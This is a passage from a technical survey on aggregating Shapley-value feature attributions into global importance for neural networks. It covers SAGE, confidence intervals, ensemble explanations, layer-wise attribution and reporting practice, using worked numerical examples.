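| (1, 1) | x₁, x₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | x₂, x₁ | 1, 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | x₁, x₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | x₂, x₁ | 1, 4, 1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | | | 1 | −1 |

The credits for x₂ range from −3 to 1, so a small sample can give a poor estimate.

Using too few replacement values in step 3 causes a different error, which more orders do not remove. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, points out that random variation in an average of B outputs raises the expected squared error by the variance of the outputs divided by B. For the empty coalition in the example, the variance is 2, so using 20 draws raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.1. To correct this, Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, calculates the prediction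 error with each half, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one. Since the halves are independent, their random deviations cancel on average.

### Credit for features that the model ignores

SAGE's definition uses conditional removal, but its standard implementation uses marginal removal, which is easier to compute. As with local scores, the choice between them can change which features seem important.

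Gnasso illustrates this with f = 2x₁ + x₃, where all features have variance 1 and x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The model never uses x₂. Under marginal removal, x₂ scores 0 and x₁ scores 4. Under conditional removal, x₂ alone explains 0.8² × 4 = 2.56 of the variance, because it helps to predict x₁. It adds nothing once x₁ is present. Each of the two comes first in half of all orders, so the scores are

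φ₂ = ½ × 2.56 + ½ × 0 = 1.28

φ₁ = ½ × 4 + ½ × (4 − 2.56) = 2.72.

In 60 simulated datasets of 500 examples, the conditional estimate for x₂ was significantly different from zero every time. The marginal estimate was significant in 5% of them, the rate expected by chance.

Gnasso calls this a conditional SAGE score, but the loss compares each prediction with the full model's output, not with the correct answer. The score therefore equals the Shapley effect of the output and is never negative. For the model x₁ + x₂ above, the scores would be (1, 1), which would not show that x₂ makes the predictions worse.

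Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) object to this kind of credit in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. They propose that a feature should have zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome to what the other features provide. Shapley values don't meet this condition. In their example, two features have a correlation of 0.6, and the outcome depends only on the first. By the same calculation as above, the second feature receives half of 0.6², or 18% of the total, so a scientist who reads the scores as a list of relevant variables would make a false discovery.

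Yasenov and Adams-Cohen reply that credit for such a stand-in is not an error, because Shapley importance is supposed to divide shared information. They consider an outcome equal to Z × W plus noise, where Z and W are independent, and a third feature Q that is correlated with Z. If the correlation is 0.8, the measures give:

| | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on its own | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value added to all other features | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
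| Shapley importance | 0.287 | 0.607 | 0.107 |

No feature helps on its own, because the sign of the product depends on both Z and W. Q helps when W is known and Z is not, so it gets some Shapley credit. That credit could be useful to someone who may not have Z. The zero in the second row is the relevant figure for deciding whether to measure Q in addition to Z and W.

A positive conditional score is therefore not evidence that a neural network uses a feature.

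### Confidence intervals

Global scores are estimates from a limited number of examples, but popular software rarely provides reliable margins of error. According to Gnasso, the developers of the R package xplainfi chose not to present SAGE's original intervals as statistical inference because nobody had established how often they contain the true value.

Gnasso's method divides the data into three parts. It estimates the relationships between features from two parts, calculates scores for the examples in the third, and repeats this until each part has been scored. The final score is the average over all examples, and the spread of the individual scores gives the margin of error. In 100 simulations with 500 examples and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time.

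Strong correlation between two features made the intervals too narrow:

| Correlation | Coverage for the first feature | Coverage for the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 95% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 93% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 68% |

More data did not solve this. When features have correlations of about 0.9 or higher, Gnasso recommends scoring them as one group or estimating the margin of error by resampling the data.

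Gnasso trained boosted trees with eight features to predict the strength of concrete. Age scored 107.9 ± 11.0 and cement 64.7 ± 10.4, so their order is clear. Fine aggregate scored 12.1 ± 3.8 and slag 10.0 ± 3.0. These intervals overlap, so a ranking by score alone, which places fine aggregate above slag, could easily be wrong.

Average absolute SHAP is harder to estimate. Suppose a feature's true score is 0 for every example, but the estimated scores are 0.1 or −0.1 at random. The average absolute score will be 0.1, however many examples are included. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that simply averaging the absolute estimated scores gives valid confidence intervals only if the errors in those scores shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, which is generally impossible.

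Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the SHAP scores and one for errors in the underlying prediction function. Average squared SHAP then requires only that the errors in the scores shrink faster than n^(−1/4) and that the correction terms meet certain conditions. Average absolute SHAP needs another change because |u| has a sharp corner at u = 0, where the scores of unimportant features lie. They replace |u| with the smooth function |u| tanh(β|u|) and increase β with the amount of data, so that the function approaches |u|. If a feature is completely irrelevant, the estimated margin of error shrinks to zero and is no longer reliable, so they recommend setting a minimum for it.

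Whitehouse and colleagues' intervals describe the true relationship between the features and the outcome, not a particular network, which makes their conditions hard to meet in deep learning. In *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026) argue that large neural networks usually learn more slowly than n^(−1/4). They cite a rate slower than n^(−1/(d+2)) for d features. With 20 features, a million times more data would not halve the error at that rate, whereas n^(−1/4) would reduce it about 32-fold. Networks can learn faster if the data have a simpler hidden structure, but one can't assume this in advance. Gnasso's method avoids part of the problem if the only aim is to describe a network treated as fixed, but it still has to estimate how the features depend on one another.

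### Averaging models or averaging explanations

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights can be equally accurate but differ in how important each feature is. One can calculate importance for each network and average the scores, or average the networks' predictions and explain the combined model.

Averaging the networks' explanations can give a different result from explaining their average prediction. Suppose the correct answer is again x₁, one network predicts x₁ + x₂, and another predicts x₁ − x₂. Each has SAGE scores of (1, −1), so the average of the explanations is also (1, −1). The average of the predictions is x₁, which has SAGE scores of (1, 0), and only these scores describe the true relationship.

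Paillard and colleagues prove that this advantage is fairly general. The error in a SAGE score depends mainly on the model's excess risk, which is the amount by which its expected loss exceeds that of the best possible model. Averaging explanations leaves the excess risk of each model unchanged, while averaging predictions usually reduces it. They give an approximate formula for LOCO (leave-one-covariate-out), which trains a second model without the feature and measures the increase in loss. If B models have outputs with correlation ρ, explaining the combined model multiplies the error by

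ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

compared with averaging the explanations. For ten models with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55. The formula assumes squared error and leaves out random error from the test data.

The experiments used random forests and neural networks with three hidden layers, on three artificial datasets with 20 features. Explaining the combined model gave more accurate importance scores and identified the relevant features better. When the models differed only in their random choices during training, the advantage was larger for neural networks than for forests, because networks are more sensitive to their initial weights.

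They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants of the UK Biobank, a large British health study. After choosing 50 of 2,922 proteins, they trained ten boosted-tree models. The combined model explained 62% of the variance, compared with an average of 54% for the individual models. Both approaches identified well-known markers such as leptin, but only the combined model gave clear importance to two insulin-like growth factor binding proteins that earlier research had linked to obesity. Nobody knows the true importance scores, so this agreement with earlier biology is only indirect support.

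Averaging the predictions first is therefore better for learning about the data. It is unsuitable for explaining a particular network already in use, because the combined model may not use a feature that the network relies on.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a neural network pretrained on many prediction tasks. For a new task, it receives a table of labelled examples and the cases to predict, and its weights do not change. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether two such models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, recover the true importance of features as well as boosted trees do.

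The simulations covered 48 settings, combining 200 or 1,000 examples, 10 or 50 features, three levels of correlation and four types of relationship between the features and the outcome. Each setting had 50 runs. In every simulation, 60% of the features were irrelevant. Some of the others were stand-ins, which were correlated with a relevant feature but did not affect the outcome themselves.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used the same importance methods with every model. They trained models on one feature at a time to measure its value on its own, used LOCO for the value it adds to all the others, and used conditional SAGE for its Shapley importance. Some of the results were:

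| What the study measured | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Three types of boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value on its own: share of important features found, nonlinear data | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 |
| Value on its own: error in relative size, nonlinear data | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053–0.098 |
| Value added to the others: error in relative size, interactions only | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
| Shapley importance: rank correlation with the truth, nonlinear data | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 |

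The foundation models were clearly better at measuring the value of single features. Part of this advantage may come from the study's design. The researchers chose the boosted trees' settings for all features together and reused them for single-feature models, which can cause overfitting, whereas the foundation models needed no such settings.

For Shapley importance, the methods performed about equally, even though the foundation models made better predictions. When the outcome depended only on interactions, the foundation models had normalised prediction errors of 0.22 and 0.27, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the trees. This seems to conflict with the finding that prediction error dominates the error in SAGE scores, but the SAGE test was too imprecise to rule out a real difference between the methods. It used only 128 test examples and datasets with ten features, and the rank correlation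 covered just the four relevant features.

The foundation models were not always better at finding features with unique value. With 1,000 examples, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and only interactions, TabPFN-3 found 67% of them and TabICLv2 found 57%, while the boosted trees averaged 75%. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen gave SAGE the true distribution of the features, which is unknown in real applications, so the results for Shapley importance may be optimistic.

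### Cancellation within a prediction

Taking absolute values prevents scores from cancelling across examples, but contributions can also cancel within a single prediction. Consider the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which outputs the difference between its inputs. At (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the output is 0 when both features or neither is present and 1 when only one is. Each feature adds 1 if it joins first and −1 if it joins second, so both Shapley values are 0. Yet resetting either feature alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Average absolute SHAP can't recover this influence, because the cancellation happens before it takes the absolute value.

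Amoukou and Brunel (2026) note in *Regional Explanations* that Shapley effects avoid this problem. Knowing an extra feature never reduces the explained variance, so no contribution is negative. If both inputs of this network are independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, the output has a variance of ¼, and each feature's Shapley effect is ⅛.

Amoukou and Brunel also criticise local Shapley values for giving credit to features that are inactive near the input. They use a model that returns x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ is positive. The features are independent and uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. When x₆ is negative, the output does not depend on x₃. But x₃ comes before x₆ in half of the orders in which features can be added, and the model then still has a 50% chance of using x₃. The Shapley value of x₃ is therefore x₃/4, while that of x₁ is ¾x₁. If x₁ is 0.2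 and x₃ is 0.8, the unused x₃ gets a higher value (0.2) than x₁ (0.15).

They prove a general formula for this effect in models that are linear within box-shaped regions. ReLU networks are also linear within regions, but the boundaries can be diagonal, like x₁ + x₂ = 2 in the example network, so the formula does not cover most ReLU networks. The same effect can still occur in them. A feature that the network does not use anywhere still has a Shapley value of zero under marginal removal.

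Amoukou and Brunel propose a method between local and global explanation, called R-LOCO. It records how much the prediction for each example worsens when a model has to do without each feature. It then groups examples with similar patterns and averages the importance scores within each group. In 50 runs on three artificial models, they measured how many of the top-ranked features were active for the given input:

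| Method | Linear in each region | Nonlinear in each region | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| Local Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| LOCO over the whole dataset | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This test defines importance as activity in the current region and excludes the feature that selects the region. Local Shapley values score low on it, which shows that they are a poor way to find out which part of a network is active. They may still be suitable for their intended purpose, which is to explain how a prediction differs from an average that includes the other region.

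R-LOCO can fail too. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, removing either feature causes the same squared error in both regions, so the method can't separate the regions. Adding the signed change in the prediction solves this case. For neural networks, the main obstacle is that the method requires training another model without each feature. The tests on real data used boosted trees with small sets of features.

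### Payoffs that are not additive

KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by approximating the payoff with a sum of individual feature scores. In *Beyond Additivity*, Jialai She (2025) argues that this sum can misrepresent payoffs such as explained variance, which has an upper limit and rises more slowly as correlated features are added. In an extreme case, a coalition of features has the same payoff as its best member alone.

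The proposed method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression, looks for an increasing function T that makes the payoff additive:

T(v(S)) ≈ Σ T(βⱼ), summed over the features j in S.

It learns T from the payoffs and also limits how many features can have a nonzero score. For the three men who answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, the Shapley value divides the $5 into $3, $2 and $0. In the new model, scores of 5, 4 and 0 describe the payoffs almost perfectly if T rises steeply enough. These scores represent each man's ability, but they no longer add up to the amount earned.

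In simulations with three relevant features, the method identified all three at low noise. With 25 features and the highest level of noise, it identified 62% of them. Explained variance was far from additive when features were correlated or when many were irrelevant.

In a study of prostate cancer, ordinary Shapley values ranked invasion of the seminal vesicles third among eight predictors of tumour volume, with more than 10% of the total importance. The new method gave it almost none. The paper presents this as a correction, partly because the variable had a p-value of 0.6 in a regression with all predictors. But that p-value tests whether the variable adds information to all the others, whereas Shapley values are designed to share credit among correlated variables, so the p-value and the ordinary Shapley ranking can both be right.

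The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values does not require an additive payoff, but without additivity the scores cannot be used to predict how a smaller set of features would perform. This matters for networks because their accuracy often levels off once a few informative inputs are present. The new method requires the payoff of every coalition, which is impractical for a large network with many inputs. Its largest sparsity test had 25 features.

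### Pixels and words

All of these methods assume that a feature means the same thing in every example. This is true of a column such as age or blood pressure, but not usually of a pixel or a word position. The fifth word of a review may be "not" in one example and "the" in another.

Suppose a network outputs the value of the brighter of two pixels, and half of the images are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). With a black baseline, the local scores are (1, 0) for the first kind of image and (0, 1) for the second, so each identifies the bright pixel. The average absolute scores over the dataset are (½, ½), which show how often each position is bright but not that the network responds to a bright pixel wherever it appears.

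Averaging scores over all occurrences of the same word, instead of the same position, only partly solves the problem. For example, "not" makes a review more negative when it comes before "good" and more positive when it comes before "bad". These effects can cancel, leaving a signed average close to zero, and the average absolute score hides the difference in direction.

The statistical results are also harder to apply. For SAGE with marginal removal, Paillard and colleagues assume that every combination of feature values can occur with a reasonable probability. Natural images badly violate this assumption, because most combinations of pixel values look like random noise. Gnasso's conditional method requires a lot of computation beyond about 100 features, and even a small image has far more pixels than that. For data with more than a few hundred features, Gnasso recommends treating each group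 of related features as a single player.

Grouping features can also restore a fixed meaning across examples. In Pollard and Wray's study of video-language models, the video, the question and the answer options had the same roles in every example, so their average shares were meaningful, whereas averages for frame 12 or word 5 would not have been. For a classifier of medical scans, one could align the images and use anatomical regions as players. The scores would then show which region matters, but not which pattern within it the network has learned to recognise.

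## Whether layer scores add up to model-wide feature importance

Turning the scores inside a network into a feature's importance for the whole model takes two steps. One step converts scores for hidden units or layers into scores for input features, and the other combines scores for single predictions across the dataset. Either step can introduce error, even if the scores it starts from are exact.

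### The example network on four inputs

Suppose a dataset contains the inputs (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 1) equally often. On these inputs, the output of the example network always equals x₁. With baseline (0, 0), the scores are:

| Input | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Exact Shapley values | Rescale scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
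| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) | (2.67, −0.67) |
| Average absolute score | | | | (1, 0) | (1.17, 0.17) |

SAGE also gives (1, 0) if the correct answers equal the network's outputs and the loss is squared error. Without any features, the prediction is always 1 and the expected loss is 1. Knowing x₁ reduces the loss to 0, and knowing x₂ never helps. However, the two scores of 1 for x₁ have different units. If the outputs and the correct answers were twice as large, the average absolute Shapley value would be 2, but the SAGE score would be 4.

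Rescale gives x₂ some importance because of its error at (2, 1). Averaging over more baselines does not solve this. If each of the four inputs serves as a baseline in turn, the average Rescale score of x₂ is 0.17 for two of the inputs and −0.17 for the other two. The exact value is 0 for every input, but the average absolute score is still 0.17 because taking absolute values prevents the positive and negative errors from cancelling.

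### What happens between the units

At (2, 1), the contributions of x₂ to h₁ and h₂ are 0.5 and −0.5, which cancel in the output. Averaging the exact values for each unit over the four inputs gives:

| | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Feature x₂ increases h₁'s contribution and decreases h₂'s, leaving the output unchanged. This matters to someone who wants to know how the network calculates its output, but not to someone deciding which data to collect.

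The result also depends on whether one takes absolute values before or after adding. The two entries for x₂ sum to 0, but their absolute values sum to 0.25, which measures x₂'s activity inside the network, not its effect on the output.

Adding units that cancel each other out can make x₂'s score arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. For example, two more units that both compute ReLU(x₂), with output weights of 1 and −1, raise x₂'s score from 0.25 to 1.25, which is more than x₁'s score of 1.

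### Why layer Shapley values cannot identify features

Two games can have the same payoff but different players. In the following games, the payoff is always the reduction in squared error on the four inputs. An absent hidden unit is set to its average activation, 0.25 for h₁ and 0.75 for h₂.

| Players | Shapley values | What the scores leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | 1 for x₁, 0 for x₂ | The effects of x₂ on the two units |
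| Hidden units | 0.25 for h₁, 0.75 for h₂ | Which features drive the units |
| The whole hidden layer | 1 | The features and the separate roles of the units |

For example, h₁ reduces the loss by 0.3125 if it joins first and by 0.1875 if it joins second, which gives an average of 0.25.

The scores in each game add up to 1 because all three games start from a constant prediction of 1 and end with the complete network. But equal totals don't let us convert one set of scores into another. Suppose we swap the dataset's two columns and the weights that connect them to the first layer. Every hidden activation and output stays the same, as do the unit and layer scores, but the importance scores of the two features change places. A formula for feature importance that used only the unit or layer scores would give the same answer for both networks, so it would be wrong for at least one.

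This argument works for any number of layers if absent layers keep their average activations. Even exact layer Shapley values therefore can't show which features matter. In Llama 3, for example, the high scores of the first layers show that the model depends on those layers, but they don't show which words in a prompt influence its answer.

One way to connect a layer or unit to the features is to remove it and recalculate the features' SAGE scores. In the example network, removing h₂ by fixing it at its average activation of 0.75 changes the scores from (1, 0) to (0.41, −0.09). Without h₂, nothing offsets the effect of x₂ on h₁, so x₂ makes the predictions slightly worse. This method requires a complete SAGE calculation for each layer or unit removed.

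### From single predictions to the dataset

A feature that matters a great deal in a few cases can have a low average score. For example, a feature that scores 5 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise averages 0.05, less than a feature that always scores 0.1. *Low resource entanglement classification from neural network interpretability* (2026) reports this problem with networks that detect entanglement, a type of connection between quantum particles. The paper uses the shap software's version of DeepSHAP to rank the networks' features, which are measurement settings. The most important settings for a particular quantum state sometimes rank low overall.

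According to *φ-Table* (2025), the usual ranking of features by average absolute SHAP value also leaves out the direction of each effect, how uncertain and stable the scores are, and how well they describe the model.

Even a score of exactly zero can be misleading. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that a feature can have a SHAP value of zero for every example in the data and still affect the predictions. Their example uses data that form a ring, but the problem can also occur with only three examples. Suppose a model has these outputs:

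| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 | x₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x₁ = 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The data consist of equal numbers of (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2). Here x₂ is enough to determine the output, but x₁ is not, because it is 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), whose outputs are 1 and −1.

With marginal removal, the payoffs at (0, 0) are 0 for no features, 0 for x₁ alone, −1 for x₂ alone and 1 for both. Feature x₂ adds −1 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature x₁ adds 0 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, so its value is 1. The value of x₂ is also 0 for the other two examples. The average absolute scores are therefore 0.67 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and selecting features by these scores would discard x₂, the only feature needed for the predictions.

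This result comes from the outputs of −5 and 5, which occur only for combinations of feature values that never appear in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is safe to discard if its SHAP value is zero for every combination of the values that the features take separately, whether or not that combination occurs in the data. They also prove a version for scores that are small but not zero. They recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before calculating the scores. Their guarantee also covers KernelSHAP, even if it approximates the Shapley values poorly.

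Shuffling changes the scores in this example to (0.89, 0.67), so x₂ no longer appears useless. But x₁ still scores higher, even though it is not needed on the real data. A low score after shuffling is a good reason to discard a feature, but a high score may only reflect the model's behaviour on impossible inputs. Conditional removal avoids those inputs. When the model's outputs are treated as the correct answers, conditional SAGE gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 0.67.

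The four-input dataset for the example network contains every combination of x₁ and x₂, so the exact score of zero for x₂ means that one can predict the outputs without it. This holds only for those four inputs. At (1, 1), the output is 0 instead of 1.

### Methods that connect the levels

Conductance produces a table of features and hidden units that directly connects two levels. Averaging such tables over a dataset preserves the row and column totals, as long as the entries keep their signs.

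Generalized DeepSHAP connects the levels through the scores at each stage of a chain of models. In their consumer-credit example, Chen and colleagues divided 22 features from real credit data among a fraud model, a credit model and a bank model. They first removed a ready-made risk score because nobody could tell what it contained. They explained predictions for 1,000 applicants, using 100 others as baselines.

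An explanation of the bank's model alone ranked the fraud and credit scores among the most important inputs. This would not help an applicant much, since the bank cannot say what those scores consist of. Passing the attributions back one more stage showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment. The bank's model was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.681 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so these findings describe the models better than they describe credit risk.

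The intermediate scores are useful here because a fraud score, unlike most hidden units, has a known meaning. The researchers also gave each feature to only one of the three models. If two companies used the same feature, the bank would have to add their results before judging its importance. For example, if h₁ and h₂ belonged to different companies, then at (2, 1) one would report a contribution of 0.5 from x₂ and the other −0.5. Both reports would be correct, but x₂ would have no effect on the bank's prediction.

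Explaining the loss instead of the prediction brings these scores closer to SAGE. Chen and colleagues explained the loss of their mortality model, which they trained on health surveys from 1999 to 2008 and tested on surveys from 2009 to 2014. Blood lead's contributions to the predictions followed a similar pattern in both periods, but its contributions to the loss were much higher in the later one. Removing blood lead for the ten people with the highest loss scores in each period also had a larger effect in the later period. This test is small, but it supports the explanation that blood lead contributed to the model's decline.

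Averaging these loss scores over a dataset gives each feature's global importance, computed through the hidden layers. In the example network, with the four inputs as both examples and baselines, Rescale attributes a loss reduction of 2 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The total is twice SAGE's because the layer-wise method calculates a separate loss for each baseline, while SAGE averages the outputs first.

The correct zero for x₂ depends on the features being independent. If (0, 0) and (2, 1) each make up 40% of the data and the other two inputs 10% each, the scores become 2.4 and −0.4. The exact loss score for x₂ under marginal removal is still 0, so averaging does not reliably remove propagation errors.

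Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, propose another signed score for a whole dataset. If gᵢ(x) is the Integrated Gradients score of feature i and y is the correct answer, the global score is

Cᵢ = E[gᵢ(X) (Y − μ)] / (σ_f σ_Y),

where μ is the average correct answer, and σ_f and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the correct answers. A feature scores highly if it tends to raise the prediction when the correct answer is above average and lower it when the answer is below average. The scores add up to the correlation between predictions and correct answers. For the example network, with the four inputs as baselines, they are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

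Lelièvre and Chen applied this method to a network that estimates the contrast of a picture from the brain activity of people looking at it. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the true contrast. The visual area V1 had a strongly positive score, while V2, V3 and V4 had negative scores. They suggest that the negative areas correct overestimates from V1 rather than worsen the predictions. This is plausible, but testing it would require training a network without those areas. The method scores only inputs and does not show which hidden units the information passes through.

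### Gaps in the literature

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) state in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that nobody had explored global Shapley explanations of a model's predictions, although similar methods existed for its loss. Their paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

The statement is too broad, because Shapley effects already divide the variance of a model's predictions among its features. In 2020, Sundararajan and Najmi listed earlier work of this kind and distinguished it from explaining one prediction. Covert and colleagues classify both Shapley effects and SAGE as measures of loss over a dataset. Shapley effects compare the predictions with the model's own output, while SAGE compares them with the correct answer. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative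 Game Theory* (2024) defines separate games for the variance of predictions and for performance. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) describes another approach, dating from 2020, that aggregates the local values over the data distribution.

Beechey and colleagues are right that averaging signed scores for predictions is uninformative. In their example, a self-driving vehicle visits two junctions equally often, and its expected future reward is 8 at the first and 9 at the second. A road sign shows a direction and a distance, either of which identifies the junction. Each feature has a Shapley value of −0.25 at the first junction and 0.25 at the second, so both averages are zero.

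They prove that each feature's average score is zero whenever the average covers the same distribution that supplies the missing values. They explain this by the efficiency axiom, but that axiom only requires the features' averages to add up to zero. Each average is zero under conditional removal because every coalition has the same average payoff, which is the model's average output. Under marginal removal, the averages are zero because every pair of examples appears twice, with the input and the baseline exchanged, and the exchange reverses the sign of every score.

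Shapley effects avoid the cancellation. The variance of the vehicle's predicted reward is 0.25, and each feature receives half of it, or 0.125. Shapley effects explain predictions globally, but they do not show whether a feature raises or lowers them.

The average can also be informative if the payoff is the reward the vehicle would actually earn with only some of the information. At the first junction, both directions lead to the destination by equally long routes, so both features score 0. At the second, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, and each feature scores 2.5 if the vehicle can use either one to choose correctly. Each feature then averages 1.25 across the two junctions. Beechey and colleagues leave open how useful such averages are.

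A brief search for papers from 2025 and 2026 found no new Shapley method that calculates feature importance over a whole dataset through the hidden layers. The closest result was *Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), a paper on mathematical invariants. It weights each hidden unit's activation by the output's gradient with respect to that unit, then uses the first layer's weights to turn the results into feature scores. This is not a Shapley calculation, and the paper uses SHAP and permutation importance to measure how much the model depends on a feature overall.

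Such a method could be built from existing parts by putting the conductance of each feature through each unit into Lelièvre and Chen's formula in place of gᵢ(x). This would produce a table for the whole dataset whose entries add up to the correlation between predictions and correct answers. For the example network, with the four inputs as baselines, the rows add up to 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and the columns to 0.25 for h₁ and 0.75 for h₂. These totals match the SAGE scores of the features and the Shapley values of the units. The match depends on the output being a sum of the units and on the predictions being perfect, so the method would need testing on deeper networks.

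### A checklist for reporting scores

Sarpong and Commey exclude most global methods from their July 2026 survey of local attribution, but discuss SAGE as the closest global relative of the local Shapley methods. They also propose ten items that every study using local attribution should report:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output it explains; what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed; the baseline |
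| The method | How features are removed; the path or sampling design; which axioms hold; the approximation error and random seeds |
| The evidence | A check that the scores depend on what the model has learned; a measure of faithfulness or stability; known weaknesses |

The list already covers whether scores are local or aggregated, and signed or absolute. For scores that pass through hidden layers, a study should also state which units or layers are the players, what replaces them when absent, and whether it adds contributions across units before taking absolute values. For global scores, it should name the dataset and say whether the payoff is the prediction, its variance or the loss. Depending on these choices, x₂ in the example network can score 0, 0.17 or 0.25 on the same four inputs.

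Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They recommend checking that the methods explain the same output, use the same features, remove them in the same way and have small approximation errors before treating such differences as real disagreement. By this standard, the SAGE score of 1 and the average Rescale score of 1.17 for x₁ do not conflict, because they measure different quantities. The Rescale score of −0.67 for x₂ at (2, 1) does conflict with the exact value of 0, because both attribute the same output relative to the same baseline.
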